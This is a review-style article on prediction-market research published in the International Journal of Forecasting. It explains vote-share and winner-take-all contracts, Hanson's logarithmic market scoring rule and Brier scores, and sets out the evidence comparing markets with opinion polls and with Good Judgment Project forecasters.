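# Prediction markets research in the International Journal of Forecasting

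## How prediction markets make forecasts, and how the journal came to study them

A prediction market is a market created or used to forecast an event. People trade contracts that pay according to the outcome, and the price serves as the forecast. Researchers, companies and betting exchanges have run such markets on elections, the spread of influenza, films' box office takings and whether projects will meet their deadlines. Much of the evidence on how well these markets work has appeared in the International Journal of Forecasting (IJF), an academic journal founded in 1985.

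The definition follows *Prediction Markets*, Vaughan Williams, Sung and Johnson's introduction to a 2019 special issue of the journal. It is broad enough to include commercial betting exchanges, whose customers may only want to gamble, as long as somebody uses the prices to forecast.

### Why a price can serve as a forecast

Knowledge about a future event is usually scattered among many people. Before an election, some have studied the polls, while others have watched a campaign closely or know how similar contests ended. A prediction market gives them a reason to trade on what they know. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a candidate wins, and trades at 60 cents. A trader with good reason to think the chance is 70% can expect to gain 10 cents on average from each contract bought at that price. Buying pushes the price up, and the expected gain shrinks as the price nears 70 cents. Traders who think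 60 cents is too high have the same reason to sell.

Since Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay, economists have held that prices gather information as well as allocate goods. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) describes prediction markets as a way to use that side effect deliberately. Traders must back their opinions with money, and will presumably risk more when they are more confident. Those who gather and weigh information well make a profit, while those who do it badly lose money and may drop out, which reduces their influence on the price.

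Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, point out that the price can be right even if some traders are irrational, as long as rational traders make the marginal trade, which sets the price. They doubt that any real prediction market is perfectly efficient, but give an example of how quickly prices can respond to news. In 2003 the betting exchange Tradesports listed a contract that would pay $100 if John Poindexter, an official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, lost his post by the end of August. Early trades put the price at about 40. On July 31 reports of a coming resignation began to circulate, and within minutes the price rose to about 80, hours before the news was widely known. It drifted back towards 50 as August went on, then closed at 96 on the day Poindexter announced a departure date. The episode is evidence that prices can respond quickly, but testing their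 accuracy requires many such contracts.

### Vote-share and winner-take-all contracts

What a price means depends on what the contract pays.

A **vote-share contract** pays in proportion to a candidate's share of the vote. If it pays 1 cent per percentage point and trades at 52 cents, the market forecast is 52% of the vote. If the candidate receives 54%, the contract pays 54 cents and the buyer gains 2 cents.

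A **winner-take-all contract** pays a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If it pays $1 and trades at 75 cents, people read the price as a 75% probability. Someone who buys at that price gains 25 cents if the event happens and loses 75 cents if it doesn't.

Both prices can describe the same candidate on the same day. If traders expect the candidate to win 52% of a two-party vote, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the candidate has about a 75% chance of passing 50%. A winner-take-all price of 75 cents can therefore be consistent with a poll showing 52% support.

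Reading a winner-take-all price as a probability also assumes that traders care only about their average gain, not about risk. Wolfers and Zitzewitz think this is reasonable when the sums are small. The assumption can fail when the event affects traders' finances. Someone who fears losing their job in a recession might pay 35 cents for a contract with a 30% chance of paying a dollar if a recession occurs, because the money would come when they needed it most.

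### The Iowa Electronic Markets

The standard case in this literature is the Iowa Electronic Markets, which faculty at the University of Iowa's business college started in 1988 with a market on that year's US presidential election. Traders invest between $5 and $500 of their own money. A presidential vote-share contract pays $1 times the candidate's share of the vote. In 1988 it paid $2.50 times the share, so each percentage point was worth 2.5 cents.

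The exchange sells new contracts for $1 as a "unit portfolio", a bundle of one share of every contract in that market. In 2004 the bundle consisted of one Democratic and one Republican share. A trader who buys the bundle can then sell either share. Someone who sells the Republican share for 53 cents has in effect bought the Democratic share for 47 cents. Since the two parties' percentages of the vote add up to 100%, the bundle always pays $1, and the exchange takes no risk.

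The bundle also keeps prices consistent, because if the two shares together sell for more than $1, anyone can buy bundles and sell the shares separately at a profit. Berg and colleagues note that a would-be manipulator therefore has to push one candidate's price up and the others' down. They also use the bundle to justify reading prices as forecasts, because traders as a group can neither gain nor lose and so bear no overall risk for which they could demand a higher return. The $500 limit also makes manipulation harder, but it equally limits how far a well-informed trader can correct a wrong price.

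Traders in the Iowa market choose to take part, and they do not resemble the electorate. In 1988 only members of the university could trade. Later markets admitted people from around the world, yet in 2000 Iowans still made up 20% of traders in the vote-share market, compared with 1% of the US population. Men made up 75% of active traders, and traders were typically young, white, well educated and from high-income families. Such a sample would be a serious defect in an opinion poll, which records how respondents themselves would vote, but Iowa traders forecast how everybody will vote, and the market gives more weight to those who trade more.

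These markets were also small. According to Berg and colleagues, 155 active traders exchanged 15,826 vote-share contracts worth $8,123 in 1988. In 2004, 777 traders exchanged 339,222 contracts worth $46,237, only $2,476 of it in the final week. By comparison, Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) reported about $14 million in trading on the online exchange Polymarket on the single question of whether the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic. The Iowa results come from small markets with capped stakes, and large commercial exchanges may behave differently.

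### Two ways to run the trading

The Iowa markets use a **continuous double auction**, much as stock exchanges do. Traders can post offers to buy or sell at any time, and a trade takes place when two offers match. If the best offer to buy is 57 cents and the best offer to sell is 60, nothing changes until someone accepts one of those prices or posts a better one. If a buyer accepts 60 cents, that becomes the latest price.

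The method needs enough traders, because with only a few, the gap between offers to buy and offers to sell can be wide and the last trade can be old. Berg and colleagues used the price of the last trade before midnight as each day's forecast, and carried over the previous day's price when nobody had traded.

The economist Robin Hanson designed an alternative for thin markets, the **logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR)**. An automated market maker, which is a computer program that takes the other side of every trade, always quotes a price. It does so with a cost function, which Gnosis' *LMSR Primer*, a piece of software documentation, gives as

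C = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b))

Here qᵢ is the net number of shares sold on outcome i, and b is a number the organiser chooses. A trader pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The current price of an outcome is exp(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of the same term over all outcomes, so the prices always add to 1.

In an example market with two outcomes, "yes" and "no", each winning share pays $1 and b is 100. Before any trade, both quantities are zero, both prices are 50%, and C = 100 ln 2 = 69.31. If a trader buys 50 "yes" shares, C rises to 100 ln(e^0.5 + 1) = 97.41, so the purchase costs $28.09, or about 56 cents a share. The price of "yes" rises to about 62%.

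If the event happens, the trader collects $50, for a gain of $21.91, which equals 100 × ln(0.622/0.5) apart from rounding. In general, a trader who moves the price of an outcome from p to p′ and keeps the shares earns b ln(p′/p) if that outcome occurs. The rule is named for this logarithmic score. Each trader receives the amount by which the new price improves the score relative to the previous price, or pays the amount by which it worsens the score. A trader who believes the chance is 70% has an expected profit of $6.91 from the 50 shares, and could raise it to $8.23 by buying until the price reaches 70%.

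The choice of b decides how far a given purchase moves the price, and how much the organiser can lose.

| b | Cost of 50 "yes" shares | New price of "yes" | Organiser's maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $43.14 | 99.3% | $6.93 |
| 100 | $28.09 | 62.2% | $69.31 |
| 1,000 | $25.31 | 51.2% | $693.15 |

If b is small, one enthusiastic buyer can push the price almost to certainty, but a large b makes a wrong price expensive to correct. The organiser can lose at most b ln 2 on two outcomes that start at equal prices, and this potential loss is in effect a subsidy for information. Chen and Pennock's *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* places Hanson's rule in a wider class of market makers whose losses are capped. Microsoft has run many internal markets on the rule, using trading formulae set out in *Hanson’s Automated Market Maker*, an article in the Journal of Prediction Markets.

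### How to score a probability

The **Brier score** is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while an exaggerated forecast of 90% averages a worse 0.25. Some researchers add up the squared differences for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure, so scores from different studies are comparable only if they use the same scale.

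**Calibration** means that stated probabilities match how often events happen, so events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone who gives both candidates in every two-way race a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, since half of all such candidates win, but these forecasts don't show which candidate is more likely to win.

A single result cannot refute a probability, unless the forecast was 0 or 100%. A candidate with an 80% chance should lose one time in five. A loss is weak evidence against the forecast, because it would be twice as likely if the true chance were 60%. A proper test needs many cases. Among 100 independent events priced at 80%, about 80 should happen, with a standard deviation of 4, so 78 would be unremarkable but 60 would be very hard to explain by luck.

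US presidential elections happen only every four years, so such a test is slow. Vote-share markets are easier to judge because each election produces a vote share that researchers can compare directly with the price.

### The journal's record

The IJF is the official journal of the International Institute of Forecasters. Elsevier publishes it quarterly, and its peer review is double-blind. Since July 2023 the journal has required authors to share data and code unless they have an acceptable reason not to, and it now checks that results are reproducible before accepting a paper. The prediction market papers of 2008 and 2019 came out before the data-sharing rule.

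The journal's best-known early result on prediction markets came from a 2008 paper by Berg and colleagues, which found that Iowa market prices were closer than opinion polls to the final vote in 74% of comparisons. In December 2016, a month after Donald Trump's election had surprised most followers of prediction markets, the International Institute of Forecasters invited papers for a special issue on the subject, with a deadline of 31 October 2017. The guest editors particularly wanted work on when markets do well, when they do not, and why, and also asked for comparisons with other methods.

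The result was eleven papers in volume 35, issue 1 (2019). EconPapers' index of the journal lists them on pages 271 to 428. Their subjects reflect the editors' broad definition. Two papers use sports betting, two are mainly theoretical, and one classifies short-term returns on the S&P 500 stock index.

In their introduction, Vaughan Williams and colleagues accept that risk aversion, bursts of trading after news, market size and market design can all affect the accuracy of prediction markets. They still conclude that, given enough time, these markets outperform opinion polls and financial markets on key measures. They consider the markets a powerful forecasting tool for users who plan the design, correct for known biases and pick the right time to use them.

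That verdict is broader than the evidence in the issue. The comparison with opinion polls comes from one paper, co-written by Vaughan Williams, and the comparison with financial markets covers only the night of the UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The editors acknowledge that the referendum and the US election had increased doubts about prediction markets. They list possible explanations without choosing between them: bad luck, traders who anchored on earlier prices or copied other traders, unusual turnout, and manipulation.

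Prediction markets appeared again in 2025, in a special issue on human judgment in forecasting, a topic the journal had already covered in special issues in 2007, 2013 and 2017. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues present its 21 articles in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*. They group markets with other ways of consulting people who know something about the question, such as structured expert panels and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accuracy. One article is about emotions in political prediction markets. In another, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compare markets with forecasters who state probabilities directly, and find that small, elite crowds do better than larger ones.

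The journal has not announced a second special issue on prediction markets. RePEc, a bibliographic database for economics, lists none up to volume 42, issue 2 (2026), and the most recent special section it lists is on the Bank of England's forecasting. The International Institute of Forecasters' newsletter, *Oracle June 2026* (2026), contains only one call from the journal, for papers on open-source forecasting software. The institute's *Call for Papers* (2026) later extended the deadline to 31 October. A different periodical, the Journal of Prediction Markets, announced in its *Call for Papers* (2025) that it planned an issue on US prediction markets for late 2026.

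Three positions run through this research:

- Markets forecast better than the alternatives, opinion polls above all, because they reward people for finding and using information.
- Much of the markets' lead disappears in a fair comparison, in which the other method receives the same care in adjusting and combining its raw answers.
- Who makes the forecasts matters more than how they are asked, so a small group with a record of accuracy can match or beat a large market.

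## Do markets forecast elections better than opinion polls?

The case for markets rests largely on Berg and colleagues' 2008 study of the Iowa Electronic Markets. They collected all the national polls they could find for the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, and kept 964. They paired each poll with the Iowa vote-share price at midnight on the last day of the poll's fieldwork, before traders could have seen its results. In 74% of the pairs, the market price was closer to the final vote than the poll was.

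### Iowa prices and published polls

Polls include undecided voters and supporters of minor candidates, so Berg and colleagues first put polls and prices on a common scale by dividing each major candidate's figure by the two candidates' total. A poll with 48% for the Democrat, 40% for the Republican and 12% for neither becomes 54.5% to 45.5%. If the Democrat then wins 52.5% of the two-party vote, the poll was wrong by 2 points. A market price of 53 cents on the day of the poll was wrong by half a point, so the market wins that comparison. Berg and colleagues counted ties as wins for the polls.

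Across 964 polls, the average error was 3.37 percentage points, compared with 1.82 for the market. More than 100 days before the election, the errors were 4.49 and 2.65 points, and in the last five days they were 1.62 and 1.11. The market had the smaller error throughout, and its lead was largest early on, when a forecast is most useful.

The market beat the polls most often between 66 and 100 days before the election, in 84% of comparisons. Seven of the ten party conventions fell in that period. A party's support in the polls usually jumps during its convention and then falls back (the convention bounce), so a poll from that week can measure opinion correctly and still forecast the November result poorly. Prices in the Iowa market showed no strong bounces.

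Single polls are also noisy, and a market price can reflect many of them at once, so the authors compared the market with a moving average of the latest five polls. The results barely changed. They also changed little when the authors compared prices with the latest available poll on every day of the campaign, or used only polls of likely voters. Averaging removes much of the random sampling error in polls, so the market's lead must have had another source.

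### Discounting early leads

Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, accepted that the market beat the raw polls, but argued that it should be compared with forecasts that adjust the polls using past elections. They explained that a poll measures how people would vote on the day it is taken, whereas a vote-share price is a forecast of the election result. Early leads tend to shrink, and anyone who looks at past campaigns can allow for that.

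Suppose a candidate leads by 55% to 45% in the spring, and in past elections only half of such a lead remained on election day. The slope is then 0.5, and the 10-point lead becomes a forecast lead of 5 points, or 52.5% to 47.5%. Suppose also that the market price is 53 cents, which implies 53% of the vote. If the candidate wins 52.5%, the market's error is 0.5 points, compared with 2.5 points for the raw poll and zero for the discounted poll.

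Erikson and Wlezien estimated the discount with a separate regression for each of the last 200 days before an election:

V = α + βP

P is the incumbent party candidate's share in the latest polls minus 50, and V is the forecast of that candidate's vote share, also minus 50. The slope β was below 0.4 200 days before the election and rose to about 0.8 by the end of the campaign. The constant α was positive for much of the campaign because early polls tend to understate support for the party in office. They estimated α and β for each election using only polls and results from earlier elections, going back to 1952, so the forecasts didn't rely on hindsight. They also allowed two days for each poll to reach the public.

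The effect on the average errors, in percentage points, was large:

| Election | Iowa price | Latest polls, raw | Latest polls, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 3.93 | 5.55 | 2.86 |
| 1992 | 5.68 | 7.06 | 4.21 |
| 1996 | 1.01 | 5.32 | 1.76 |
| 2000 | 0.84 | 3.08 | 1.16 |
| 2004 | 0.89 | 1.52 | 0.79 |
| All days | 2.41 | 4.46 | 2.13 |

These errors are larger than those in the Iowa study, partly because the two studies counted differently. Erikson and Wlezien counted each day once, while Berg and colleagues counted every poll, and 368 of their 964 polls came from 2004, when errors were small.

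The market was closer to the result than the raw polls on 75% of days, but closer than the discounted polls on only 45%. When Erikson and Wlezien averaged a week of discounted polls, the polls' error fell to 1.7 points, and they were closer than the market on 63% of days. Discounting market prices in a similar way did not eliminate the polls' advantage. That advantage came from the 1988 and 1992 elections, however. Over the three later elections, the market's average error was about 0.9 points, compared with about 1.2 for the latest discounted polls.

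Erikson and Wlezien also turned their poll forecasts into probabilities of victory and compared these with Iowa's winner-take-all prices from 1992 to 2004. The poll-based probability was closer to the outcome on 87% of days, but this measure favours extreme forecasts. If a candidate's true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has one of 0.30. The poll-based forecasts were generally more extreme than the prices, and the candidates they favoured mostly won. Four elections are too few to tell whether such extreme probabilities were justified.

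Berg and colleagues used raw polls partly because they wanted evidence that would apply to questions without a long record of polls, where nobody could estimate how much to discount the polls. They also noted that election forecasters had not agreed on the best way to adjust polls, and that the media report raw figures, which the public treats as a sign of the likely result. Pollsters have published raw figures since a commission on the polling failure of 1948 recommended it.

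The first of these reasons is a good one for a company that wants to forecast something new. It is weaker for US presidential elections, where decades of polls exist and a simple regression was enough to remove the market's advantage. Media reporting matters to a reader choosing between a headline poll and a market price, but it doesn't show that the price contains more information.

### Hundreds of polls, five elections

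Berg and colleagues dropped overlapping reports from tracking polls, which replace only part of their sample each day, but the remaining 964 polls were still not independent tests. If traders in July correctly judge that a lead will fade, the market can beat dozens of polls in a row for that one reason. Erikson and Wlezien's daily comparisons, 159 in 1988 and 198 in each later campaign, have the same problem. They calculated odds of less than one in 10,000 that a trader following their discounted polls would have lost money, but added in a footnote that the data came from only five elections.

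A more cautious comparison counts each election once. The Iowa market had a smaller average error than the raw polls in all five elections, which would happen by luck one time in 32 if the two methods were equally good. This supports the claim that Iowa prices were better forecasts than raw polls. The latest discounted polls beat the market in three of the five elections, which is no evidence that either is better.

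The advantage of the discounted polls was also small in money terms. Erikson and Wlezien (2012) later wrote that a trader could historically have profited in the Iowa market by betting on them, but they estimated a return of about 1.4% in the vote-share market.

### Correcting both sources

Studying many races at once provides more evidence. In *Forecasting Elections*, Rothschild (2009) followed 74 state-level races, 50 for president and 24 for the Senate, over the last 130 days of the 2008 campaign. The prices came from Intrade, a commercial exchange with winner-take-all contracts on individual states.

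Rothschild objected that Erikson and Wlezien had corrected the known biases of polls but not those of markets. Prices on such exchanges tend to be too low for strong favourites and too high for outsiders, partly because traders pay fees and have to tie up their money until election day. The correction, which other researchers had estimated from presidential markets between 1880 and 2004, was

probability = Φ(1.64 × Φ⁻¹(price))

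where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A price of 50 cents stays at 50%, 60 cents becomes 66%, and 85 cents becomes about 96%. For the polls, Rothschild fitted a trend through all of a race's polls and then discounted it as Erikson and Wlezien had done. A further comparison was with the probabilities on FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's forecasting website, which made its own adjustments to the polls.

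Before the correction, Intrade's prices were slightly less accurate on average than FiveThirtyEight's forecasts. The corrected prices were more accurate than both poll-based methods in the presidential races, significantly so until mid-September. The advantage was greatest early in the campaign and in uncertain races. There was little difference in the Senate races. Rothschild also tested whether each source added information to the other. Intrade's prices did in almost every version of the test, but in most versions there was no clear evidence that the polls did.

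This answers part of Erikson and Wlezien's case, since they had concluded that prices contained little useful information beyond the polls. But the 74 races all took place in one year, and the Democrat or the party out of office won nearly every uncertain one. Intrade's prices also moved too far towards John McCain after the Republican convention, as did FiveThirtyEight's forecasts, and Rothschild's simpler poll-based method did better for a time.

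Reade and Vaughan Williams (2019) developed a method for converting the vote shares in polls into probabilities of winning, so that they could compare polls with the large winner-take-all markets on Intrade and Betfair, a betting exchange. Their paper, *Polls to probabilities*, appeared in the International Journal of Forecasting's 2019 special issue.

Converting a forecast vote share into a probability of winning depends on how far the final vote may differ from the forecast. A forecast of 52% means about a 91% chance of winning when the standard deviation of the forecast error is 1.5 points, 75% when it is 3 points, and 63% when it is 6 points, as it might be many months before the election. A researcher who misjudges this uncertainty can therefore make good polls look like bad probability forecasts.

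Reade and Vaughan Williams then separated bias, the average error, from precision, which is how consistent the errors are. A forecaster who always overstates the Democratic vote by 3 points is biased but perfectly precise, while one who is 6 points too high in one election and 6 points too low in the next is unbiased but imprecise. The converted polls did well on bias, and the markets did better on precision. Vaughan Williams and colleagues considered precision the more informative test, because a user can correct a known bias in either source. That is reasonable if the bias is stable, but a correction estimated from past elections can fail when the bias changes.

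Vaughan Williams and Reade had reached a similar result in *Forecasting Elections* (2016), using 19,277 poll observations from 394 US elections. After they corrected the polls for bias, the markets were more precise than the polls and had similar bias. Market forecasts also improved as the election approached, while the polls seemed to get worse. In the Iowa study, by contrast, the polls' error fell from 4.49 points more than 100 days before the election to 1.62 points in the last five days. The 2016 paper covered state elections and party primaries as well as presidential contests, so findings about timing may not carry over from one kind of election to another.

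### The 2024 election

The 2024 US election gave researchers far larger markets to study. *Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the campaign. On PredictIt, an exchange that caps each trader's stake, 93% of markets predicted the outcome better than chance on the eve of the election. The figure was 78% on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, and 67% on Polymarket, which is based offshore and had the most trading.

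Clinton and Huang also found signs that prices were inefficient. Identical contracts had different prices on different exchanges, and chances to profit from the gaps were most common in the last two weeks, when prices should have been most efficient. Prices in some markets tended to reverse the previous day's movement, which suggests that traders had overreacted.

These are serious objections to the idea that a price is the best possible summary of what people know. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence. They measure only whether a price predicted the outcome better than chance, so a forecast of 51% and one of 99% receive the same credit. They also depend on which contests a platform lists. If a platform lists many close races and prices every favourite at 67%, the favourites will win 67% of the time when the prices are perfectly calibrated. The exchanges did not list the same contests,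 so a platform with a lower percentage may simply have had harder ones.

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared forecasts of the same contests, partly with trading data that Kalshi provided. They averaged daily Brier scores, where lower is better, from October 7 to election day, or for as long as Kalshi's contract traded in that period.

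| Forecaster | National race | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

Silver Bulletin (Silver's later forecasting publication), FiveThirtyEight and The Economist all used models based on polls. In the national race every market did better than every model, and PredictIt came behind Kalshi and Polymarket, the reverse of the order in Clinton and Huang's figures. The House districts were an exception. This may be because trading was thin, as Kalshi opened those contracts only six days before the election and they attracted just $236,000 in trading, but six days is too short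 to be sure.

The markets' lead over the models in the national race is less impressive than the table suggests. The larger markets gave Donald Trump an average chance of 57% to 60%, and the models gave him 50% or 51%. A win is only slightly more likely if the true chance is 57% than if it is 50%, so Trump's victory is weak evidence for the markets. Had he lost, a steady forecast of 57% would have scored worse than a steady 50%, at about 0.32 against 0.25. The seven battleground states amount to fewer than seven independent tests, because Trump won them all and polling errors tend to run in the same direction across states.

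Crane and Strumpf also calculated how much a trader would have gained or lost by trusting each model and betting against Kalshi's prices. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes this kind of profitability test, which Rajiv Sethi and co-authors used in 2025, as an alternative to counting correct predictions. In the national race, the trader would have lost between 92 and 100 cents of every dollar. In the Senate races, the trader would have roughly broken even, and in the House districts, a trader who trusted FiveThirtyEight would have gained 58 cents per dollar. However, the national loss comes from a single outcome, because nearly all the bets were on Kamala Harris and became worthless when she lost.

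Saiegh's *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* was less favourable to the markets. In its analysis, poll-based models underestimated Trump's chances, prediction markets tended to overestimate them, and forecasts derived from options on the S&P 500 stock index did better than both. But Trump's victory in one election can't show that a forecast of 60% was too high.

### Using prices and polls together

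A forecaster can also average the market and poll forecasts. If a market forecasts 54% of the vote, discounted polls give 51%, and the candidate receives 52%, the errors are 2 points and 1 point. The average forecast is 52.5%, with an error of half a point. Averaging helps most when the errors fall on opposite sides of the result. When both forecasts are too high, the error of the average forecast equals the average of the two errors, so the forecaster still avoids the larger one.

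Graefe and co-authors (2014) and Rothschild (2015) both studied combined election forecasts in the International Journal of Forecasting, part of what Vaughan Williams and colleagues called a developing interest in combining methods. More recently, in *When Do Prediction Markets Improve Election Forecasts?*, Rossbach (2026) measured when market prices improve on a model that combines polls with "fundamentals", meaning background conditions such as the state of the economy. Rossbach averaged the model's forecasts with market prices for a fixed set of Senate and governors' races in 2022 and 2024.

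Ninety days before the election, averaging the model's forecast with market prices lowered its Brier score by 28% in both 2022 and 2024. At 30 days, the reduction was 5% in 2022 and 14% in 2024. On the day before the election, adding the prices made the forecast worse in 2022 and made little difference in 2024. The early gain was larger in competitive races and in races with few polls. Rossbach found the same pattern in archived forecasts for 56 presidential contests in states and districts.

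The timing fits what Rothschild found in 2008, but not what Erikson and Wlezien found in the Iowa markets, where prices performed worst against discounted polls early in the campaign. The kind of race may explain the difference. National presidential polls are plentiful even in the spring, so traders have little to add to them. In a Senate race with two or three polls by August, traders who know the candidates or the state may add more. Rossbach compares the average only with the model, so the 28% gain does not show that the average would also beat the market price.

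The two sides disagree largely about what should count as a poll's forecast. Berg and colleagues compared market prices with polls as published, while Erikson and Wlezien compared them with polls that had been statistically discounted. Both results hold on the Iowa data. The remaining disagreement is over whether traders know anything that polls and past elections do not already provide. Erikson and Wlezien thought the differences between Iowa prices and the discounted polls were mostly noise. Rothschild's and Rossbach's results suggest that some of the difference reflects real information in state races months before the vote.

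## Do markets beat forecasters who are simply asked?

Supporters of prediction markets argue that trading reveals information that direct questions miss, because traders have money at stake. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) reasoned that if this theory is right, asking traders what they believe should add no information beyond the market price.

A fair test must compare markets with another method that produces probabilities. One such method is a **prediction poll**, in which organizers ask forecasters for the probability of an event, score them and combine their answers.

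### How a prediction poll combines its answers

Much of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team from the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere. It competed in a 2011–2015 tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency. The questions were mostly geopolitical, such as whether China would seize the Second Thomas Shoal before 2014. Forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed.

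The project's algorithm first discarded old answers. In the ordinary teams of the final season, it used roughly the most recent 20% of forecasts on each question. It then took a weighted average, in which the most accurate forecaster counted about 16 times as much as one of median accuracy. Finally it pushed the average away from 50%, a step called extremising:

p̂ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Here p is the weighted average, and a value of a above 1 makes the forecast more extreme. Suppose three recent forecasts are 80%, 70% and 40%, with weights of 4, 2 and 1. The simple average is 63%, and the weighted average is 71%. With a = 1.5, the value used for the ordinary teams, the final forecast is 80%.

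The last step, extremising, makes sense when forecasters know different things. If three people start at 50% and each finds a separate, independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%, the combined evidence justifies about 93%, but their average is still 70%. If all three have read the same news article, 70% is right and extremising makes the forecast worse. The project therefore used earlier seasons to set the parameter *a*, as it did for the weights, which an organiser with no past questions can't do.

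### The same questions for traders and forecasters

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and co-authors randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a continuous double auction with play money, a prediction poll in which they worked alone, or a prediction poll in which they worked in teams. The participants made forecasts on 261 events over two seasons of the tournament. Teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. The experiment excluded the project's superforecasters.

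In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. When the full algorithm combined the forecasts, the team polls were more accurate than the market, and their lead was greatest early in long-running questions. But the team forecasters had the benefit of working together, which the traders did not.

Dana and colleagues compared market prices with the traders' own stated beliefs on 113 yes-or-no questions, so both came from the same people. The project had assigned these 535 participants to its double auction. Before placing an order, each trader had to state the probability of the event. The study's Brier scores, like the project's other scores below, are on the doubled scale, where a forecast of 50% scores 0.5.

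| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Stated beliefs, simple average | 0.283 |
| Most recent 20% only | 0.249 |
| Also weighted by track record | 0.217 |
| Also extremised | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of price and extremised beliefs | 0.210 |

The algorithm took the stated beliefs from clearly worse than the market to slightly better, though the small lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Averaging beliefs with prices gave the same score as beliefs alone but beat the market more consistently. The average did better than the price on 85% of questions, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.004).

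This is good evidence that the price didn't reflect something the traders knew. It doesn't show that the organisers could have done without the market. Traders saw the latest price and the best offers before they stated a belief, so their answers already included some of what other traders had contributed.

Most of these traders seem to have taken the question seriously, even though nobody paid them for accurate answers. Only 16% of orders would have lost money on average if the trader's stated probability were right. Traders with more accurate beliefs also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.55.

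### Elite crowds and ordinary crowds

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) asked in *Crowd Prediction Systems* how much the choice of forecasters matters compared with the choice between a market and a poll. The International Journal of Forecasting published the paper in 2025.

They first tested whether the double auction had put markets at a disadvantage. In the tournament's third season, the project had randomly assigned about 1,300 traders to either a double auction or an LMSR market, which uses an automated market maker. Over 147 questions, the LMSR market scored 0.211 and the double auction 0.245 (lower is better). The double auction did worst on questions with few traders and soon after a question opened. The polls' victory in 2017 was therefore probably due in part to a market design that suited the task badly.

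The main test used 136 questions from the fourth season and 1,095 forecasters. Members of the elite crowds had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. Of these, 122 traded in an LMSR market and 139 answered team polls. Each system also had more than 400 ordinary forecasters.

| System | Ordinary crowd | Elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| LMSR market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll, full algorithm | 0.203 | 0.156 |
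| Team poll, simple average | 0.228 | 0.166 |

Using an elite crowd instead of an ordinary one lowered the Brier score by 0.045, or 21%. Using a poll instead of a market lowered it by 0.015, which was not statistically significant. Even a simple average of the elite forecasters' answers beat the full algorithm applied to the ordinary crowd. Because the researchers chose the elite forecasters by their performance on earlier questions and tested them on new ones, luck in the earlier seasons can't explain their lead.

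The tie between polls and markets is less certain than the gap between crowds. With a standard error of 0.010, the data are compatible with the polls leading by about 0.035, which would matter in practice, or with the markets leading very slightly. However, only the polls had been extremised. When Atanasov and colleagues extremised the elite market's prices with the value they had used for the elite polls, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the polls' 0.156.

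Elite crowds were better than ordinary ones at discrimination, which means giving high probabilities to events that happened and low ones to events that didn't, but they were no better calibrated. Using fewer elite forecasters reduced accuracy only slightly. The simple average of two of the ten elite teams, or 24 to 28 people, scored 0.176, compared with 0.166 for all ten.

Besides having better records than the ordinary crowd, the elite forecasters worked with one another, were invited to workshops and were unusually active, answering more than 70% of the questions on average. An organiser who selects the top 2% but can't keep them interested may see a smaller gain. The researchers also didn't assign the elite to systems at random. Of the 107 who had been in elite team polls the season before, 85 chose to stay, which may have helped the polls slightly.

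Both markets and polls can identify skilled forecasters. Top traders who moved into elite polls did as well as newcomers who had qualified through polls. Among ordinary forecasters, poll rankings were more stable from one season to the next than market rankings, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.20 respectively. Luck plays a larger part in market rankings because a single large bet can decide a trader's earnings.

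Robin Hanson, who designed the LMSR and was on another team in the tournament, discussed the paper in *Elite-Only Financial Markets* on Overcoming Bias. He accepted its advice for a private manager who has enough forecasters and questions and trusts whoever selects the elite. For public institutions, he would keep markets open to as many people as possible, because officials who decide who may trade could face pressure to favour insiders.

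Hanson also imagined a stock market restricted to the top 2% of speculators. Skilled speculators make most of their profits from less skilled ones, so without a subsidy they would have much less to win in an elite-only market, and prices might be less accurate. The Good Judgment Project's market used play money, so its elite traders didn't face this problem.

### Comparisons outside the tournament

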